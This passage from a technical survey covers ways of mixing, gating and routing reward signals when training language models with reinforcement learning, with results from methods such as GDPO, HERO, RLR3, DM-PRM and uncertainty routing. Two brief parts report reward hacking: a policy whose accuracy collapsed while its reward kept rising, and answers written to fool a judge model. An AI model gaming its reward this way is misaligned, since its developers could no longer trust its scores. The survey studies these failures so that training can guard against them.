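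The transformation also reduces the benefit of improving an answer that is already good. With a KL weight of 1, raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes an answer about ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed reward.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. At the same distance from the starting model, the transformed sum produced more answers that beat the starting model's median on both properties. In a separate test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference score made no difference on its own. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score, which sets the zero point for each prompt, made the results worse.

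Both reward models in that experiment were scalar. A pairwise GRM could directly supply the probability that an answer beats a reference answer. A pointwise GRM gives marks such as 7 out of 10, which are not probabilities, so a developer would first have to measure how often answers with a given mark turn out to be good. The independence assumption is also doubtful if the specialist and the GRM respond to the same quality. If both reward polished prose, for example, the sum counts polish twice.

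A verifier is the extreme case. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of zero, the logarithm is minus infinity, and no score from the other model can offset it.

### Normalising each reward before adding

A simpler way to deal with unequal spread is to normalise each reward separately, as in Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (*GDPO*; Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). For each reward, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then weights and sums the results and normalises the totals across the whole training batch, so that using more rewards does not lead to larger updates.

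Ordinary GRPO discards information when it normalises a sum of rewards. Suppose two answers can each earn two yes-or-no rewards. GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it beats the other on one reward or on both. Under GDPO, its advantage before the batch step is twice as large when it beats the other on both.

In one experiment, language models learned to use software tools from a correctness reward that ranged from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 32.8% under GDPO and 30.2% under GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% under GDPO and 76.3% under GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs.

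Giving both scores equal spread does not settle disagreements between the models, though. In the pair of answers, the terse one has a normalised verifier reward of +1 and a normalised GRM mark of −1, and the polished one has the reverse. With equal weights these cancel, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. In the group of four, the correct answer A gets +1.64 before the batch step, but the polished but wrong answer B still gets +1.08.

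Separate normalisation can also magnify noise. If a GRM gives four answers 7, 7, 7 and 8, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct answer in a group of four gets from the verifier. The one-mark difference may be chance, since a GRM samples its judgements and may mark the same answer differently a second time. Liu and colleagues used only rule-based rewards, so their results do not show how serious this problem is with a GRM. *JudgePanel* (2026) later used GDPO to train a judge on several rewards at once.

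### Gating on correctness

Even after normalisation, a larger weight does not reliably give a reward priority. In the mathematics experiments with GDPO, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Early in training, the policy learned to write short answers and its accuracy fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight on the length reward barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers attribute this to the policy optimising whichever reward is easier to earn. A GRM's bias towards polished answers could cause the same problem, since polish is probably easier to learn than sound reasoning.

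They then used a gate, so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. These are the results on AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Overlong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With the gate and GDPO together, the policy became more accurate than before training while writing far fewer overlong answers. Changing the reward weights also had more predictable effects. Lowering the weight on the gated length reward steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

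For a verifier v and a GRM mark g with weight w, a gated reward is:

reward = v × (1 + w × g)

With a weight of 0.3, the terse correct answer gets 2.2 and the polished wrong one gets 0. No positive weight can reverse that order. When several answers are correct, the GRM's score still ranks them.

Researchers at Meta introduced a precursor, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), in 2024. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes CGPO's "mixture of judges", some rule-based and others language models, which check whether an answer meets a set of constraints. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives the training objective as maximising a separate reward subject to those constraints and to a limit on drift from the reference model. The survey reports gains over standard RLHF of 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a test that includes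 science and reasoning questions.

A hard gate has two drawbacks. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing, however much the answers differ in quality. The gate also repeats the verifier's mistakes, which can be frequent. Tao and colleagues tested several verifiers on 750 answers to the HardVerify-Math problems. The best rule-based one accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones, and another accepted only 10.1% of the correct ones. Their scalar reward model, with a low threshold for acceptance, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

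### HERO: grading within the verifier's verdicts

Tao and colleagues designed Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO) to keep the verifier's verdict in charge while still grading the answers it rejects. HERO first sorts a group of answers into those the verifier accepts and those it rejects. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each set. If s is an answer's position between the lowest score in its set (0) and the highest (1), the reward is:

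- rejected answers: −α + 2αs, which lies between −α and α
- accepted answers: 1 − β + 2βs, which lies between 1 − β and 1 + β

For problems that are easy to check, α and β are both 0.05. Rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so the two ranges can't overlap. For harder or mixed problems, α and β are both 0.1, which widens both ranges.

If the GRM's marks from the earlier table replace the reward model's scores, HERO gives A a reward of 0.95, B 0.05, and C and D −0.05 each. After GRPO's normalisation, A has an advantage of +1.72, B −0.42, and C and D −0.65 each. The policy moves away from B, the polished mistake, but less strongly than from the two worse answers, C and D.

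Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems. Each cell below gives average accuracy first on four easily checked test sets, then on two hard-to-check sets, where GPT-4o compared the answers with references.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
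| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average every time. It gained the most when trained on easily checked problems, even on hard-to-check tests, which makes sense if the method depends on a verifier that sorts answers correctly. On HardVerify-Math alone, HERO reached 73.2%, about 12 points more than the best weighted sum of the same two rewards. A second, weaker base model also improved on average, but by less. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference.

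Most of the benefit came from grading wrong answers. A version that graded only the rejected answers and gave all accepted ones the same reward scored 61.4% on the easily checked tests and 68.4% on HardVerify-Math.

But grading wrong answers also exposes the policy to the reward model's errors. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, and the reward model scores one well above the other three, which tie. HERO gives them 0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05. These differences are tiny, but dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges them, and the top answer gets +1.73. In such a group α has no effect, and the reward model's scores alone determine what the policy learns. They aren't reliable enough to be the only training signal for long. When Tao and colleagues trained with the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems, the policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test collapsed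 while its reward kept rising, a case of reward hacking.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. In an ablation, this weighting raised accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 69.4% to 73.2%, but with 250 problems, that gain is only a little more than one standard error. The weight multiplies all rewards in a group equally, so it would cancel out if the trainer divided by the group's standard deviation.

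A GRM could replace HERO's scalar reward model, but its coarse scores would suit the method less well. If a set contains only 6s and 7s, the rescaling moves them to the two ends of the range, just as it would with 1s and 10s.

### Assigning a reward type to each task

Many developers avoid mixing scores by giving each prompt either a verifier or a generative judge, depending on the kind of task, and training one policy on all the prompts. GRPO normalises rewards within each prompt's group, so it never compares a verifier's score directly with a judge's.

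In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way on four kinds of task. Programs checked the mathematics answers and ran tests on the code. For general questions, the prompt listed the right answer among 15 plausible wrong ones, and the policy had to write it out so that a program could match the text. For creative writing, a language-model judge compared the policy's piece with another and rated it better, worse or equal.

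The researchers compared joint training, which mixes all the tasks in each batch, with a curriculum that trains on one task after another. They chose the order by measuring how much training on each task changed accuracy on the others. The order they predicted would work best was code, mathematics, general questions and then writing.

| Policy | Mathematics | General questions | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
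| Before training | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| RL on that task only | 56.9 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 78.3 |
| Joint training | 54.8 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 83.0 |
| Curriculum | 60.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Joint training improved three of the four tasks but left mathematics slightly worse than before. The curriculum used the same kinds of reward and did better than joint training on all four. Keeping the scales apart therefore does not stop the tasks from affecting one another. Li and colleagues found that training on writing made the policy's word choices more random on every task, while training on mathematics and code made them less random. This is consistent with the better results of the curriculum, which left writing until last.

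*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a similar division at a larger scale. Rule-based checkers score logic, code and instruction following. For science and mathematics, a language model checks the answers. In a test of 450 training steps, this gave results 2% better on average than a rule-based checker. For prompts without a checkable answer, a pairwise GRM compares each answer with a fixed reference and estimates its chance of winning. That estimate, reduced if the answer is too long, becomes the reward.

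For open-ended prompts, the StepFun team also gave zero reward to answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language, regardless of the GRM's output. For research reports, a judge marked each rubric item as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. The team converted these three grades to two because the middle grade often did not match experts' preferences.

During the GRM's own training, a second model, MetaRM, lowers the GRM's reward when it reaches the right verdict through faulty reasoning. In a 200-step test, policies trained with the improved GRM scored 0.5% to 3% higher on every benchmark.

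Developers evidently disagree on which kind of model suits open-ended work. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) and *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describe the same basic split between verifiers and GRMs. In *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), by contrast, a scalar reward model scores creative writing and other open-ended tasks, while a GRM that reasons before its verdict compares science and mathematics answers with references.

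All these systems fix the assignment in advance. A router could instead choose a judge for each answer, for example by how uncertain the specialist is. More importantly, assigning each task to a single judge works poorly for prompts that are only partly checkable. In the paracetamol question, a program can check the dose but not whether the warning is clear. If the verifier scores the answer, the policy gets no credit for the warning, and if the GRM scores it, a reassuring tone may make up for a wrong dose.

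### RLR3: mixing criterion by criterion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply the division inside each prompt. Their method, RLR3, is for models that answer questions about images. Several frontier models write a rubric for each training example, and each criterion has a weight and a label, "essential" or "additional". The method scores each criterion in one of two ways:

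- If a program can check the criterion, a language model first extracts the relevant value from the answer, such as a time or a list. The program then compares it with the target.
- Otherwise, a language model judges the criterion and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

The same trained GRM does both the extraction and the judging, but is given only the information needed for each. It is never given the image, because it might then work out the correct answer itself and credit the policy with it. During extraction, it is also not given the target value, because it might copy that value instead of extracting the policy's.

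The scores then need rescaling, because two transcriptions of a document might score 0.91 and 0.99 on a similarity measure even if one has many more errors. RLR3 stretches each criterion's scores within the group of answers, but uses a threshold to keep good and bad groups apart. If all the scores are above the threshold, it spreads them from 0.5 to 1, so these two would become 0.5 and 1. If all are below it, it spreads them from 0 to 0.5. Only groups with scores on both sides use the full range. Without this rule, the best of several failing answers could get full credit.

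Next, the method adds the weighted scores, then sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Additional merits therefore can't offset a critical failure. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce the reward to zero.

For the paracetamol question, the rewards would depend heavily on which criteria are labelled essential. If only the dose is essential, the answer with the right dose and no warning gets a positive reward, while the answer with the wrong dose and the refusal get zero. If the warning is essential too, all three answers get zero and the policy learns nothing from them. A rubric writer has to label enough criteria as essential that the rubric prevents harm, but not so many that no answer passes.

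Yu and colleagues compared RLR3 with training on verifiable final answers alone. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three public datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The starting model scored 73.5.

| Training data | Final answers only | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are modest but consistent. For both methods, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably a little high. RLR3 also had more information to learn from, because frontier models wrote detailed rubrics for it. The comparison supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the gate or the rescaling contributed.

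A separate audit gives more direct evidence for using programs where possible. Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 deliberately bad answers and measured how often the GRM gave them undeserved credit. The rate for answers designed to fool the GRM was 18.0% when the program did the final check, 21.2% without the program, and 22.4% when the GRM could see the target values. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% in all three cases, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the difference.

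### DM-PRM: adding credit for each step

A general model can also judge the steps that lead to an outcome. This matters for agents because they may take dozens of actions before a verifier checks the result, and GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, including the useless ones.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use a general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They call their method DM-PRM, for decision-model process reward model. After each attempt, the model reads a log of the actions and their results and estimates whether each step made progress towards the goal. It needs no training on labelled steps. If p is the probability for a step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group's attempts, then:

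credit = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

advantage of the step = advantage from the outcome + w × credit

The method adds the credit after GRPO has normalised the outcome rewards, so the two terms have similar spreads. The minimum divisor of 0.1 limits how much the formula amplifies noise when scores are nearly equal. If σ is 0.02 and a step's probability is 0.04 above the mean, ordinary normalisation would give a credit of 2, while this formula gives 0.4.

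The step credit is most useful when every attempt fails. In the first round of training on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, this happened with 9 of 16 groups. The outcome then says nothing about how to do the task, but the decision model can still reward finding and opening the right cupboard. With a small Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, adding step credit to GRPO had these effects on success rates:

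| Test | GRPO | GRPO with step credit |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 59.1% | 72.2% |

The ALFWorld results are averages over three training runs, and the gain in familiar rooms appeared in all three. The method also improved two stronger algorithms that already assigned some credit to individual steps, but by less.

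WebShop required a different baseline. An untrained agent often selects the wrong options and buys the wrong product, so the decision model gives low scores to selecting and buying, and high scores to searching and going back to earlier pages. Comparing each step with the average of all steps would teach the agent to keep browsing instead of buying, even though it must buy something to succeed. Fan and colleagues found this problem before training by checking the average score for each kind of action. They then compared each action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases, and lowered w from 1 to 0.3.

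Unlike a gate, this formula can give a step positive credit even when the attempt fails. This makes it useful early in training, but the added credit can also change which behaviour the policy ends up learning. The decision model returns a probability without written reasoning and scores a 50-step attempt in a few seconds. A GRM could be used to judge each step on the same question, but it would have to generate a written judgement every time, and coarse scores would make the useful steps harder to distinguish.

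## Choosing which model judges each answer

Routing scores each answer or pair with only one reward model. This saves computation when one of the models is slow, and it can avoid using a model on answers it judges badly. However, the router has to choose before anyone knows which model is right. Routing methods differ mainly in the information they use to choose.

| Routing by | Router's input | What the developer needs |
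|---|---|---|
| Task label | The prompt's domain | A label for every prompt and each model's accuracy in each domain |
| Learned choice | The text of the prompt, sometimes with the answers | Labelled pairs that every model has judged, or feedback from the policy's training |
| Uncertainty | How unfamiliar the pair is to the cheaper model | An uncertainty estimate, a threshold and a stronger judge |

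### Task labels

The simplest form of routing gives each kind of task a fixed judge, as Omni-Thinker does. This routing takes almost no compute and is a strong baseline. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, tested four small scalar reward models on 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, keeping only pairs that at least one of the four judged correctly. The best single model got 87.7% right. Their per-domain results imply that using the most accurate model in each of the five domains would have given 89.6%. That figure is slightly optimistic because the same pairs are used to pick the models and to score them. Still, a router that Wu and Lu trained to choose a model for each pair reached only 87.9%.

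Labels ignore differences within a domain, though. Mathematics includes sums that any model can check and proofs that few can follow.

### Learning the choice during training

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward model as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown results and observes only the result of the option it picked. The program has to balance using the option that has worked best so far against trying the others.

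LASeR picks one reward model for each batch of prompts. The policy generates 30 answers to each prompt, the chosen model scores them, and LASeR pairs better answers with worse ones. The policy then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. LASeR rates the reward model by the negative of the training loss, so the rating is higher when the policy learns that model's preferences easily.

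To choose, LASeR averages the policy's internal representations of the batch's prompts into a vector c, and gives each reward model k a value:

value of model k = c·θₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c)

The first term uses learned weights θₖ to predict the payoff. The second adds a bonus for models with little history on similar prompts, as recorded in the matrix Aₖ. The algorithm, called LinUCB, chooses the model with the highest total to score the batch.

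The method is convenient because it needs no correct answers, but this is also its main weakness. The payoff measures how learnable a reward model's preferences are, not whether they are right. For example, a reward model that always preferred the longer answer would produce very consistent pairs and could receive a high payoff.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each. Average accuracy on three tests of common sense, mathematics and general knowledge was 76.3% with LASeR. It was 74.9% with the reward model that ranked highest on RewardBench, 74.7% with a reward model chosen at random for each batch, and 73.7% with the average of all four scores. Training with LASeR also took about half as long as training with the average, because only one reward model scored each batch.

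LASeR lost this advantage when Wu and Lu ran it with another policy and other reward models, scoring below the best single reward model on all five of their tests. They report that LinUCB often settled on one model after a few batches. Their own method, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair and starts from a router trained on about 50,000 labelled pairs. During policy training, it keeps a probability distribution over each model's weights, draws weights at random from it, and picks the model with the best predicted performance under those weights. Models whose performance is uncertain are therefore still chosen occasionally. BayesianRouter beat the best single model on every test, for example by 75.7% to 74.5% on grade-school mathematics.

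Wu and Lu also replayed the 2,939 labelled pairs through the routers to check how often the chosen model's verdict was right. A router that learned only from the training loss chose a model with the right verdict 85.7% of the time, which was worse than always using the best single model. The router trained on labelled pairs reached 87.9%, and combining the two reached 88.2%. Most of the benefit came from the labels, and it depended on having labels for similar data. On held-out pairs from one of its training datasets, the router scored 90.3%, against 81.4% for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, its lead was only 0.3 points.

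### Routing by uncertainty

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast scalar model by default and calls a slow generative judge only for unfamiliar pairs of answers. The scalar model is built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The judge is DeepSeek-R1, prompted to compare the two answers but not specially trained to do so.

The scalar model is pairwise. It reads a prompt with two answers and estimates the difference between their rewards. Xu and colleagues trained it on 6,766 human comparisons, showing it each pair in both orders.

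They avoided a pointwise Bradley-Terry model because its scores have no common zero, which makes uncertainty about a single score ill-defined. Suppose two such models are trained on the same data, and one scores a pair of answers 1 and 2 while the other scores them 6 and 7. A developer who measured uncertainty by how much the models' scores differ would find a gap of 5 on each answer, even though both models score the second answer higher by 1. The difference between two rewards doesn't depend on where zero is, so uncertainty about it is meaningful.

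A stronger judge can help resolve only some of that uncertainty. If people are evenly split between two good condolence letters, the judge has no mistake to correct. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, as when a pair contains code in a language that the training comparisons barely cover. A judge with broader knowledge may well get that pair right. An estimated difference near zero can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, so Xu and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty separately and use only that to decide which pairs to send to the judge.

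*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) supports the distinction in another setting. It tested ways to choose which of a judge's decisions to hand to a better source. Routing by how close the judge's scores were captured 5% of the possible gain, while routing by the width of the confidence interval the judge gave for each score captured 26%. Scoring each answer several times and measuring the spread worked about as well, so a developer can also get a usable uncertainty estimate when the first model is a GRM.

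Xu and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty with a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which measures how far a pair lies from the training data. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its inputs, which helps distances in the model's internal representation stay meaningful. A final layer turns that representation into a vector φ and a raw reward difference g. After training, one more pass through the data builds a matrix Σ, which is small in directions where training pairs were plentiful. For a new pair:

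uncertainty u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

estimated reward difference p = g / u

The scaling factor λ is 10. The value of u is close to 1 for a familiar pair and grows as the pair becomes less like the training data. If g is 1.0 and u is 1.25, the estimate shrinks to 0.8. The scalar model computes both numbers in a single run, whereas an ensemble would need several.

If u is at or below a threshold, the system uses p. Otherwise the judge reads the pair and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Policy training then uses RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a relative of GRPO. In RLOO, an answer's advantage is its average reward difference from the other answers in the group, so it can be computed from pairwise differences alone.

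### Accuracy and running time

Xu and colleagues compared their router with one that sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random:

| Benchmark | Pairs routed | Accuracy, by uncertainty (%) | Accuracy, at random (%) | Time, by uncertainty (s) | Time, at random (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 107 | 107 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 540 | 361 |
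| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 609 | 541 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 1,113 | 1,113 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 518 | 518 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 2,200 | 1,979 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 3,007 | 2,615 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5,642 | 5,642 |

On RewardBench, routing about a quarter of the pairs by uncertainty closed two-thirds of the gap between the scalar model and the judge. On RM-Bench, closing a similar share of the gap required routing 44.1% of the pairs. Most of the improvement there was in mathematics, which rose from 59.5% to 83.5%, and code, from 54.2% to 78.3%.

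Counting judge calls understates the time uncertainty routing takes, because the judge takes longer on unfamiliar pairs. But uncertainty routing is still more accurate than random routing when both take the same time. On RewardBench, routing 24.1% of pairs to the judge by uncertainty took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while routing 42.5% at random took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

The gains in policy training were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts with four answers each, which makes 116,736 pairs. The judge's host accepted 200 requests a minute, so judging every pair would have taken almost ten hours. Judging the 21,363 pairs that the router selected at its lowest threshold took at least 107 minutes.

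| Reward for the policy | Pairs routed | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | – | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| Scalar model only | None | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| Random routing | 17.5% | 28.5 | 26.0 |
| Uncertainty routing | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.5 |

The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard are about two points either way, so uncertainty routing's 1.3-point lead over random routing could be due to chance. But uncertainty routing beat random routing on both tests at all three thresholds that Xu and colleagues tried. They didn't train a policy with the judge alone, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement routing captured.

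### Verdicts and scores on one scale

DPO uses only the order of two answers, so the routers of Nguyen and colleagues and of Wu and Lu don't need to compare reward sizes across models. RLOO also uses the sizes of the rewards, but the judge gives only a verdict. Xu and colleagues turn the verdict into a number by assuming that the judge is right with probability 1 − ε. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is σ⁻¹(1 − ε), or ln((1 − ε)/ε). For a tie, they set the difference to zero.

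With ε = 0.01, the judge's verdict becomes a difference of 4.6, while a pair that stays with the scalar model might get 0.8. This can reorder answers even when the two models agree. Suppose the scalar model ranks A above B and B above C, with a difference of 0.8 between neighbours and 1.6 between A and C. Only the pair of B and C is unfamiliar enough to go to the judge, which also prefers B.

| Answer | Advantage, scalar model only | Advantage, verdict worth 4.6 | Advantage, verdict worth 2 |
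|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| B | 0 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| C | −1.2 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

With a verdict worth 4.6, training favours B over A, although neither model preferred B to A. B benefits only because its comparison with C went to the judge. In this example, any value above 3.2 has this effect. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would not change this, because it rescales all three advantages equally.

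In their training runs, Xu and colleagues used a difference of 2, which keeps A ahead in this example. Since σ(2) is 0.88, this difference corresponds to a judge that is right 88% of the time, close to the judge's measured accuracy of 88.1% on RM-Bench. In general, it would be sensible to set ε from the judge's error rate on routed pairs. A fixed difference still gives a narrow win and an overwhelming one the same reward. Counting wins for every pair would put both models on one scale, but it would discard the scalar model's information about how much better an answer is.

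A developer can also handle uncertainty without a second judge by giving uncertain scores less influence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does this by reweighting GRPO's advantages. In its example, a wordy, heavily formatted answer ignores a request to be brief but gets a high, unreliable score. That score raises the group mean, which GRPO compares every answer in the group against.

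### Confident errors

This kind of router can correct an error only if it sends the pair to the judge. The SNGP estimate measures how familiar a pair looks, so if the scalar model learned a mistake from its training data, the affected pairs get low uncertainty and never reach the judge.

The safety questions in RewardBench may be an example of this. The scalar model got 89.4% of them right. With 42.5% of all pairs routed, uncertainty routing raised this only to 90.0%, while random routing raised it to 91.6%. The gap is small, but we would expect it if the scalar model had low uncertainty on many of the safety questions it got wrong.

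Sending confident errors to a second model helps only if that model gets them right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a fast decision model of the kind that DM-PRM uses, on 5,003 rubric judgements with human labels. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

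Routing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model therefore gained little accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct labels, the best combination beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points. The main benefit of routing was lower cost, since the language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev. Some of the errors that Jev and the language models shared may come from the human labels. Both gave lower ratings than people on most of the graded criteria, and the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics didn't state.

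Xu and colleagues had more to gain from using their judge because it was 20 points more accurate than their scalar model on RM-Bench. For other pairs of models, a developer can estimate how often the scalar model is confidently wrong by checking a random sample of its confident verdicts. The check should use human labels or a verifier where possible, since a judge that makes the same errors as the scalar model would miss them.

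### When the judge is the weaker model

Routing by uncertainty assumes that the second model is better on the pairs it receives. Average accuracy is only a rough guide to whether it is. On RewardBench's chat questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.5%, slightly below the scalar model's 95.8%. With 42.5% of all pairs routed to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on chat reached 98.3%, higher than either model alone. DeepSeek-R1 must therefore have been more accurate than the scalar model on the unfamiliar pairs routed to it and less accurate on the rest.

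The assumption can also fail. In the RewardBench 2 results from mid-2025, leading scalar models beat strong reasoning judges on safety. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared the same Qwen3 models judging with and without written reasoning. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge, it brought little improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy, despite using more computation. Their router, RACER, learns from labelled pairs when to use reasoning within a fixed compute budget.

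If the scalar model is a safety specialist and the second judge is a generalist, high uncertainty shows only that the specialist may be wrong. The developer also needs to know how accurate both models are on the uncertain safety pairs. If the generalist is less accurate on them, the router should leave those pairs with the specialist or send them to people. Setting a separate uncertainty threshold for each domain would let the router account for this difference in accuracy.

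### A router that also checks high scores

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction*, tested a different rule while training a customer-support agent for Alibaba's cloud service. A small reranker scores how well the agent's reply matches an expert's, from 0 to 1. A larger reasoning judge scores the same thing but takes about ten times as long. The system uses the reranker alone only when its score is between 0.6 and 0.9. Below 0.6, the reward gives 5% of the weight to the reranker's score and 95% to the judge's. Above 0.9, the weights are 72% and 28%.

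In one case, a customer asks whether an event notice means a database will move, but doesn't identify the database. The expert replies by asking for its ID.

| Reply | Reranker | Judge | Combined reward | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident general answer | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Long, authoritative answer | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Asks for the ID | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

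The reranker and the judge each give the highest score to a different wrong reply, but the combined reward ranks the right one first. The margins are much narrower than they should be, and the combined reward changes abruptly when the reranker's score crosses 0.9. If the reranker had scored the right reply 0.91 instead of 0.88, that reply's combined reward would have fallen to 0.82.

The trained agent's replies scored 0.429 for consistency with expert replies under the combined reward, 0.413 under the judge alone and 0.389 under the reranker alone. Computing the combined reward took 129 GPU-hours, compared with 170 for the judge alone. The saving was modest because about two-thirds of the replies still went to the judge. Ma and colleagues adapted RACER to the same task. With several acceptable expert replies per question, their method scored 0.441 and sent 68.0% of replies to the judge, while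 RACER scored 0.421 and sent 75.1%.

The consistency score is somewhat biased towards the combined reward, because Ma and colleagues fitted the reward's thresholds and weights to ratings from the same group of language models that produced the score. A study of 1,000 real support tickets is a more independent test. Engineers accepted 46.0% of replies from the agent trained with the combined reward, 44.8% with the reranker and 44.5% with the judge.

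Ma and colleagues set the thresholds before training and kept them fixed. They note that fixed thresholds may work less well as the policy's answers change. The share of answers scored without the judge stayed near 32% throughout training, but this doesn't show whether the reranker remained as accurate on those answers.

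## Training one reward model on several domains at once

Mixing scores and routing both require two reward models throughout policy training. A developer can avoid this by training one GRM to judge every domain. The most direct method is mixed-domain RL, which pools labelled pairs from all the domains and rewards the GRM for correct verdicts. The main risk is interference, where training on one domain makes the GRM worse at judging another.

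A generative model seems a sensible choice for a generalist, which will meet requests unlike its training data. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar and a generative model on the same general preference data. The scalar model was more accurate on new pairs from the same source, and the generative model was more accurate on RewardBench, whose pairs came from elsewhere. They call this result preliminary.

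### RM-R1: two judging procedures in one model

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prompt the judge to label each request "reasoning" or "chat" and then follow the procedure for that label. For a reasoning request, such as mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its own solution. For a chat request, a category that includes safety questions, it writes a rubric, weights each criterion, explains the weights and compares the answers.

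The judge first learns to imitate about 8,700 judgements with written-out reasoning from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is then trained with GRPO, using rewards for its verdicts on a pool of general preference pairs, 8,000 code pairs and 10,000 mathematics pairs. Some versions start from a model that already reasons at length and skip the imitation stage.

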